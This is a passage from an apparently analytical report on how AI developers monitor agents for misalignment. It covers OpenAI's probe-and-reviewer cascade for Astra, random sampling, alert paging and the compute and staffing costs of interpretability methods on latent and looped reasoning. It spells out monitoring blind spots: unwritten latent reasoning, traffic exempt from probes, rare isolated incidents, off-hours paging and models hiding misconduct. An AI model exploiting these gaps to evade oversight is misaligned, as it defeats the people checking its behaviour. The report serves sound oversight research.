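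The delay can be longer when an agent works for hours without finishing a turn. OpenAI is therefore moving to checks at least every 30 minutes for frontier training and internal Codex use. Under that schedule, an action might wait 30 minutes for review, and an alert might take another 15 to reach a person. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The pause would then come up to 75 minutes after the action, if the automated investigation fits within the 15 minutes for paging.

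The monitors work asynchronously, so training doesn't have to wait for them. When they flag a training example, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. Otherwise the model might learn to hide its misconduct to protect its reward.

### Only the probes read activations

If Astra did some reasoning that it never wrote down, only the probes in layer 0 of this system would measure it directly. The reviewer and the investigators work from written reasoning, actions and records. Layer 3 could still establish that an agent had made an unauthorised connection, because network logs don't depend on what a model writes. It would be much harder to establish why, or to find a plan that the agent hadn't yet acted on.

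The probes also can't raise an alert alone, because a text-reading model has to confirm whatever they flag. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as listing activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI is investigating, although OpenAI already had probes in its system. The card probably lists it because those probes select cases for a chain-of-thought monitor rather than replace it.

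OpenAI also uses activations for a separate purpose, detecting harmful users, as Google and Anthropic do with their probes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, and built on those safeguards for Astra.

Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean either that the probes are so sensitive that they flag most of this traffic and save little compute, or that they miss some kinds of misconduct and could wrongly clear serious cases. Sending everything to the reviewer makes sense for high-risk work in either case, but it means the first check on this traffic depends on text.

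This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which describes a monitoring system "starting with activation classifiers" that run at every sampled token, meaning every token the model generates. The post says OpenAI requires this monitoring for training runs with tools.

OpenAI may have changed the system between August and October, or the August post may have described the usual route and left out the exceptions. OpenAI may also still score the exempt traffic with probes but no longer use the scores to choose which parts the reviewer reads. This scoring would take almost no compute and would let OpenAI compare the probes' scores with the reviewer's verdicts on the same cases. The public descriptions don't show which explanation is right. The September escape happened in a training run, so if the exemption already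 applied, a monitor reading text caught it without a probe.

### What a random 5 percent can find

OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes didn't flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still evaluating whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. A random sample is a sensible way to look for them, because it doesn't require labelled examples of the behaviour being sought.

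It works much better for recurring problems than for isolated ones. If the probes miss a single incident, there is a 5 percent chance that the reviewer will see it anyway. If the same problem occurs in n separate cases, the chance of reviewing at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which passes 50 percent at 14 cases and 95 percent at 59. If the reviewer recognises the problem only half the time, it takes 119 cases to reach 95 percent. The odds are better for a long-running agent if OpenAI samples parts of its work separately, since each part gets another chance.

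The sample also lets OpenAI estimate how many problems the probes miss. Suppose the probes pass a million cases, the reviewer reads 50,000 of them, and investigators confirm ten real problems. The best estimate is then 10 / 0.05 = 200 problems in the million, though with only ten found, the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 370. The estimate counts only problems that the reviewer can recognise. If a latent plan left no trace in the text, the reviewer could clear the transcript, and OpenAI would wrongly count it as a success for the probe.

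### Why monitoring costs a fifth of the compute

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored model, and said the figure varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. The September safety overview mentions only a "significant compute cost" for extending the monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. The 20 percent estimate predates both that extension and the October description, so the current figure may well be different.

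The probes can account for little of the 20 percent. Even a linear probe on each of 200 layer outputs would add only about 0.002 percent to the compute for a forward pass as large as Llama-3.3-70B's. The rest has to come from the later monitoring stages, where language models read transcripts and write out their judgements.

Monitors may be almost as large as the models they monitor. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two other versions, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. If a reviewer uses as much compute on a case as the agent did, the total compute for review depends heavily on how many cases it reviews.

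Suppose the probes flag 10 percent of traffic. The random sample adds 5 percent of the remaining 90 percent, so the reviewer reads

0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.145,

or 14.5 percent of all traffic. At equal compute per case, this adds 14.5 percent to the bill. Now suppose 2 percent of the reviewed cases go to investigators that use 20 times as much compute on each as the agent did. That adds 0.145 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.058, for a total of 20.3 percent. OpenAI hasn't published its real escalation rates, but none of these assumptions is extreme.

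The random sample alone accounts for 4.5 percentage points of that total. Anthropic's whole cascade added about 1 percent to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Anthropic had an easier job, though, because it used a classifier built on a small model to look for a particular kind of misuse in the exchange itself.

Traffic that skips the probes could explain the 20 percent in a different way. Suppose it makes up 30 percent of the total, and the reviewer uses only half as much compute as the agent. Leaving out the investigators, the overhead is

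0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.145 × 0.5 ≈ 0.20.

About three quarters of that comes from traffic that goes straight to the reviewer. Better probes wouldn't reduce it much unless OpenAI trusted them enough to end the exemption.

Repeated checks also add to the total, because each time the reviewer reads all the context the agent had when it acted. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens in each of ten turns, a reviewer that starts over at every turn reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and eventually 10,000, for a total of 55,000, or 5.5 times what the agent produced. Checking the same work twice as often raises the total to 105,000. Keeping the attention data from earlier checks in memory would avoid most of this repetition. Reading also uses chips more efficiently than writing, since a model can process existing text in parallel, so counts of tokens or operations somewhat overstate the reviewer's share of the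 actual cost.

### How much of the work reaches people

The most useful alert count comes from an earlier system, in which GPT-5.4 monitored OpenAI's internal coding agents. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that, as of March 2026, about 1,000 moderate alerts had gone to human reviewers and none had reached the highest severity. Reviewing 1,000 alerts takes 83 hours at five minutes each or 500 hours at half an hour each, and one team could handle either. Making an attribution graph for each alert would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

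Critical alerts need more people. Under the August procedure, an alert about a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If one person from each team spends the full 30 minutes on it, each alert takes 1.5 person-hours, so 100 alerts take 150.

The timing of false alarms seems to be a bigger obstacle than the total hours. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping paging active around the clock for every workload. Suppose the company monitors 100,000 agent runs a day, a third of them at night. The whole system could then raise a false critical alert on only about one run in 33,000 if it is to wake someone no more than once a night on average. The probes and text monitors discussed earlier had false-alarm rates hundreds or thousands of times higher,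 which helps explain why OpenAI uses so much compute to investigate cases before anyone sees them.

Paging people only during business hours protects their sleep but can delay their response to an alert. If business hours are nine to five on weekdays, they cover 40 of the week's 168 hours, and an alert just after closing on Friday could wait 64 hours for a person. Some critical alerts can automatically pause the affected work in the meantime. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic, so a person would have to find those alerts another way.

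Alerts could become less frequent without the model behaving any better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but its reasoning is also harder to monitor, so some of the difference could come from problems that the monitor missed. If that happened in deployment, reviewers would have fewer alerts to check, but more problems would go undetected.

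For external users, OpenAI avoids most of the labour by not routinely sending flagged cases to its own reviewers. Its monitoring system for these users covers tool use by models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold. For developers who connect their own software to the models, it covers requests that use tools when they go through the Responses interface, but not the older Chat Completions interface. The system can also have less context for some customers because OpenAI has promised not to retain their data. When the system pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action. In other products, the task stops. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

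This makes customers responsible for the review work, including handling false alarms. OpenAI warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the monitor wrongly paused one task in 10,000, a service running 10 million tasks a day would have 1,000 interrupted. If each interruption took five minutes to review, users would spend about 83 hours a day checking harmless actions.

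## All the methods priced on the same traffic

OpenAI's 20 percent overhead and Anthropic's 1 percent are hard to compare because the two companies run different monitors on different models and traffic. This section uses a hypothetical workload to compare the methods on the same model and traffic. Suppose an operator runs a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B. The model handles a million sessions a day and uses 10,000 reasoning tokens in each, or 10 billion tokens a day. All results for this workload are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured.

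The workload is small by the standards of the largest providers. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said the company's model interfaces were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, or 32 trillion a day. At that rate, Google would process the whole workload in 27 seconds. Token totals can be a misleading measure of use, and The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that an earlier Google figure mostly reflected computing effort. Computing effort matters more than usage for pricing a monitor, but much of Google's total could be text that its models read rather than reasoning they produced.

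### One day's bill

The model performs 140 billion operations per token for its weights. Attention adds 13 billion on average, if we use the higher of the two counts given at the start and an average context of 5,000 tokens. That makes 153 billion per token and 1.5 quadrillion per session. The text monitor has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. It reads each transcript once, at 18.6 billion operations per token. The totals leave out prompts, final answers, the monitor's written verdicts and all fixed costs.

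The analyst hours need more assumptions:

- A probe or text monitor working alone raises an alarm on 1 percent of sessions, and each alarm takes a person five minutes.
- The cascade sends 5.5 percent of sessions from a probe to the text monitor, as Anthropic's does. People then see 0.05 percent of all sessions, the share of queries that Anthropic's system would have refused.
- For vocabulary projection, a person reads the top ten words at every position, at 250 words a minute.
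- Each session gets one attribution graph, for one output token. The software traces back from 5,000 features, and each trace takes as much compute as a forward pass over the session. Reading the graph takes one to two hours.
- For automatic annotation, pruning leaves 585 features, the annotating model uses 10 billion parameters per token, and people spend ten minutes on the most interesting 1 percent of graphs.

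| Method | Added compute, relative to the model's own | Analyst hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 0.00001% | 833 |
| Text monitor, 8 billion parameters | 12% | 833 |
| Cascade of the two | 0.7% | 42 |
| Vocabulary projection, one layer | 1.4% | 6.7 million |
| Vocabulary projection, all 80 layers | 110% | 533 million |
| Attribution graph, read by hand | 5,000 times | 1 to 2 million |
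| Attribution graph, annotated automatically | 5,012 times | 1,667 |

The probe uses about a millionth of the text monitor's compute, but the two need the same number of reviewers if they raise the same number of alarms. Reviewing alarms for 833 hours a day takes 104 people working eight hours each, so an operator choosing between the two should care a great deal about small differences in false alarms. Even a much bigger probe would add little compute. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes one with 12.6 million parameters, roughly 1,500 times as many as a linear probe needs here. Applied to every token, it would add 0.02 percent to the compute. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it ran in under a millisecond, while generation took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

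Vocabulary projection at one layer takes little compute, but reading its output takes a lot of time or compute. Ten words at each of 10,000 positions make 100,000 words per session, which would take an analyst almost seven hours to read. The operator could instead give the lists to the text monitor in chunks of 10,000 tokens, but that would take about 1.2 times the model's own compute, almost 90 times as much as the projection. A program like the one that searched Coconut's thoughts for sums needs no reader, but it works only where the operator knows what to search for.

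Annotating a graph takes more compute than building it for short prompts, but less for long sessions. Annotating a graph with 585 features took about 40 times the compute of building the Dallas graph. For a 10,000-token session, building the graph takes about 400 times the compute of annotating it. The estimate of 5,000 forward passes to build a graph may well be too high, because Ameisen and colleagues hold the feed-forward outputs fixed and their backward passes skip those layers. If each pass takes only a tenth of the assumed compute, building the graph still takes 500 times as much compute as running the session.

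The estimate of analyst hours for graphs is probably too low, because it comes from much shorter prompts and nobody has reported how long a person needs for a trace of 10,000 tokens. Automatic annotation would also cost about $600,000 a day at the price Patel and colleagues paid for graphs of that size, not including the work of checking the results.

### Longer reasoning and more loops

Looping needs one more assumption, the share of layers that repeat. Let half of them do so, as in Huginn. The effective depth, D, is then

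D = 40 + 40R,

which is 80 layers for R = 1, 200 for R = 4 and 1,320 for R = 32. With H for the length of an activation, linear probes take

- 2HT operations at one fixed point
- 2HTR at one repeated layer in every loop
- 2HTD at every layer output.

A fixed point here means one layer in one loop, such as the last. The number of readings there doesn't depend on R, although the operator may have to retrain the probe if R changes. Vocabulary projection scales the same way, except that the compute per reading is multiplied by the size of the vocabulary.

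Guan and colleagues count 2H operations for a probe that reads only the last token, whatever the length of the response, so its compute also doesn't grow with T. On complete responses, it ranked harmful cases as well as their rolling probe did, with an AUROC of 0.972 against 0.971. But when the probes had to predict a harmful answer from the chain-of-thought alone, the last-token probe scored 0.43, worse than guessing, and the rolling probe scored 0.70. The second test is closer to monitoring latent reasoning, so skipping most positions looks like a poor way to save compute that was already negligible.

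The model's own compute also rises with T and R. Ten times as many tokens take about 18 times as much compute, because attention is computed over more text. Four loops multiply the original total by 2.5, and 32 loops multiply it by 16.5. The next table gives each monitor's compute as a share of the model's new total.

| | T = 10,000, R = 1 | T = 100,000, R = 1 | T = 10,000, R = 4 | T = 10,000, R = 32 | T = 100,000, R = 32 |
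|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own compute | 1 | 18 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 292 |
| Linear probes, every layer output | 0.0009% | 0.0005% | 0.0009% | 0.0009% | 0.0005% |
| Text monitor | 12% | 16% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Cascade | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Projection, one fixed point | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Projection, one layer in every loop | 1.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
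| Projection, every layer output | 110% | 62% | 110% | 110% | 62% |
| Possible edges in a full attribution graph | 1.4 trillion | 140 trillion | 8.6 trillion | 380 trillion | 38 quadrillion |

At 32 loops, the text monitor's share of compute falls from 12 percent to 0.7 percent, but only because the model does far more work for each written word. The monitor still reads the same 10,000 tokens and gets no direct information about the extra work. If looping also shortens the written trace, as in Zhou and Lu's construction, the monitor has less to read and uses even less compute. An operator who tracked only the monitoring overhead could mistake this loss of coverage for an improvement in efficiency.

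Probes can run on every layer output without falling behind the model. Each additional layer output adds 16,384 probe operations per token, far fewer than the model uses to produce that output.

The cascade's row uses a constant escalation rate of 5.5 percent, but Google's results give reason to doubt that the rate would hold for long inputs. If the probe escalated half of the 100,000-token sessions, the cascade's overhead at R = 1 would be 7.8 percent instead of 0.9 percent.

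Attribution graphs grow fastest because they record influences between pairs of features. Suppose that every layer output has a active features at each token, so the session has

F = aTD

of them. A feature can influence another only at a later layer and at the same or a later token. That rules out about three quarters of the ordered pairs, which leaves roughly

F² / 4 = (aTD)² / 4

possible edges. Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, spread over 80 layers, gives a ≈ 2.9 and F = 2.35 million, hence 1.4 trillion edges. Saving them at two bytes each would take 2.8 terabytes for one session. Multiplying T by ten multiplies the edges by 100, and going from one loop to 32 multiplies them by 16.5², or 272.

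These counts apply before pruning, and limiting the graph to 5,000 features avoids nearly all of that growth. The limited graph takes about 5,000 times the model's own compute, even as the model's compute rises. But those 5,000 features make up a shrinking share of the active features, falling from 0.2 percent in the original session to about 0.001 percent with 100,000 tokens and 32 loops. The most influential features might still account for much of the answer, though nobody has tested this at such lengths.

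### Saving activations or running the model again

An operator who wants to examine a session later can save its activations or save its tokens and recompute the activations when they are needed. At two bytes per number, all the activations from one session take

10,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 13.1 gigabytes.

Storing the activations from a million sessions a day would take 13.1 petabytes, so the system would have to write 152 gigabytes every second. At four bytes each, the tokens take 40 kilobytes per session, or 40 gigabytes a day. With 32 loops, the activations grow to 216 gigabytes per session, while the tokens still take 40 kilobytes.

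Replaying the tokens takes about as much compute as the original session, so replaying 1 percent of sessions would add about 1 percent to total compute use. Saving the tokens is clearly the better choice when the number of sessions to replay is close to the number people can study.

Replaying all traffic would double the compute, so probes that cover all of it should run while the model is working. The operator can save the probes' scores, which take about 20 kilobytes per probe per session, but can't use them to train a new probe. An operator who expects to need a new probe could save a single layer's activations for perhaps 1 percent of sessions. At 164 megabytes per session, that comes to 1.6 terabytes a day.

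For an exact replay, the operator needs the same model weights and every token the model received, including hidden instructions and the results of tool calls. A recurrent-depth model also requires the loop count. If the model decides for each token when to stop looping, the operator has to record each decision, which takes about one byte per token.

For a model like Huginn, the operator also needs the random starting state. Saving a starting vector for every token takes 164 megabytes per session, as much as a layer of activations, but the operator can instead save the seed, the short number from which the software generates the random numbers, in a few bytes. The seed reproduces the starting state only if the replay uses the same generator and draws the numbers in the same order. Processing all the positions in parallel could change that order unless the operator plans for it.

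Rounding can still produce small differences. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000 + 4 and rounds the result to 1,000, then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add numbers can change with the software or the number of simultaneous requests. A bit-for-bit match therefore requires the same numerical settings and order of operations.

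An approximate replay is probably good enough for most analysis. It is less suitable for explaining why a probe raised an alarm when the score barely exceeded the threshold, because a small difference in the replay could put the score below it.

Continuous-thought models need the most care because their latent steps leave no tokens to save. If all 10,000 reasoning positions were latent, saving the vector the model feeds back at each step would take 164 megabytes per session, 1/80 of the storage needed to save every layer. An auditor can use these vectors to recompute the other activations in a single parallel pass instead of one step at a time.

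### What 100 analysts would see

If the operator employs 100 analysts who each spend eight hours a day on attribution graphs, at one to two hours per graph, they finish 400 to 800 graphs a day. That is enough for 0.04 to 0.08 percent of sessions, and each graph explains one of the session's 10,000 tokens.

If a behaviour occurs in one session in a million, the chance that a random sample of n sessions contains it is

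1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

This chance is 0.04 to 0.08 percent for one day's graphs and 14 to 25 percent after a year of work without a day off. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3 million graphs, or 10 to 21 years. The analysts would still have to choose a token that reveals the behaviour and make sense of its graph.

The formula doesn't depend on total traffic. A provider with 3,000 times as many sessions would have 3,000 times as many cases of the behaviour, but 100 analysts would be no more likely to find one. An operator can learn about common behaviour from a random sample at any scale, but finding rare behaviour requires either far more graphs or some way of choosing the sessions.

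The operator can use a detector to make that choice if its makers anticipated the behaviour. The operator's million daily sessions contain one real case on average. With a probe as accurate as McKenzie and colleagues' best, reviewers would spend 833 hours a day to find 0.43 real cases, or about 1,900 hours per case. If half the real cases made it through the cascade, reviewers would need about 83 hours per case. Interpreting graphs of randomly chosen sessions would take 1 to 2 million hours per case.

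The service might also lack the compute to produce enough graphs for the 100 analysts. Each full-length graph takes 5,000 times a session's compute, so the 400 to 800 they can read in a day would take as much compute as 2 to 4 million sessions, or two to four times the day's traffic. A fifth of the service's compute would produce only 40 graphs a day, which ten analysts could read at two hours each. At that rate, a random sample would take 68 years on average to include a one-in-a-million case. If the backward passes take a tenth of the assumed compute, the same fifth would produce 400 graphs a day, just enough for the 100 analysts at their slower pace.

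### Which methods fit which traffic

To compare the methods, we assume the operator can use up to a fifth of the model's own compute on any one of them, roughly what OpenAI estimated for its monitoring in August. A method that takes c times the compute of a session can then cover 0.2 / c of all sessions. An activation oracle asking one question about a whole session takes about twice the session's compute, so it can cover a tenth of them.

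| Method | Sessions covered by a fifth of the compute | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | All | All traffic |
| Cascade of a probe and a text monitor | All | All traffic |
| Text monitor | All | All traffic, for written reasoning |
| Vocabulary projection, one layer | All | All traffic, if software can score the words |
| Vocabulary projection, every layer | 18% | Flagged or sampled sessions |
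| Natural language autoencoder, 50 tokens per session | 13% | Flagged or sampled sessions |
| Activation oracle, one question | 10% | Flagged or sampled sessions |
| Natural language autoencoder, every token | 0.07% | Offline study |
| Attribution graph, one output token | 0.004% | Offline study |

The methods in the middle of the table could serve as the missing second stage for latent reasoning. If a probe escalated 5.5 percent of sessions, asking an oracle one question about each would add about 11 percent to total compute, slightly less than running the text monitor on every session. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than compute, because an oracle that often gives made-up answers would leave people to check many of the escalated sessions themselves.

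With loops added, probes still fit all traffic at R = 32, and projecting every layer output still takes 110 percent of the model's compute. The text monitor fits more easily, but it becomes less suitable if the model moves reasoning from the text into the loops. If a continuous-thought model wrote nothing before its answer, the monitor could judge only the question, the answer and any actions.

Offline study can use short prompts instead of full sessions. A graph for a prompt as short as the Dallas one would take 2,350 passes over ten tokens, or about twice the compute of one 10,000-token session. Making 800 of these graphs a day would add less than 0.2 percent to total compute, and analyst hours would again be the limit. If an alarm points to a particular step, an analyst can try to reproduce it in a short prompt and graph that instead. She would still have to show that the model takes the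 step for the same reason as in the original session, where thousands of tokens came before it.
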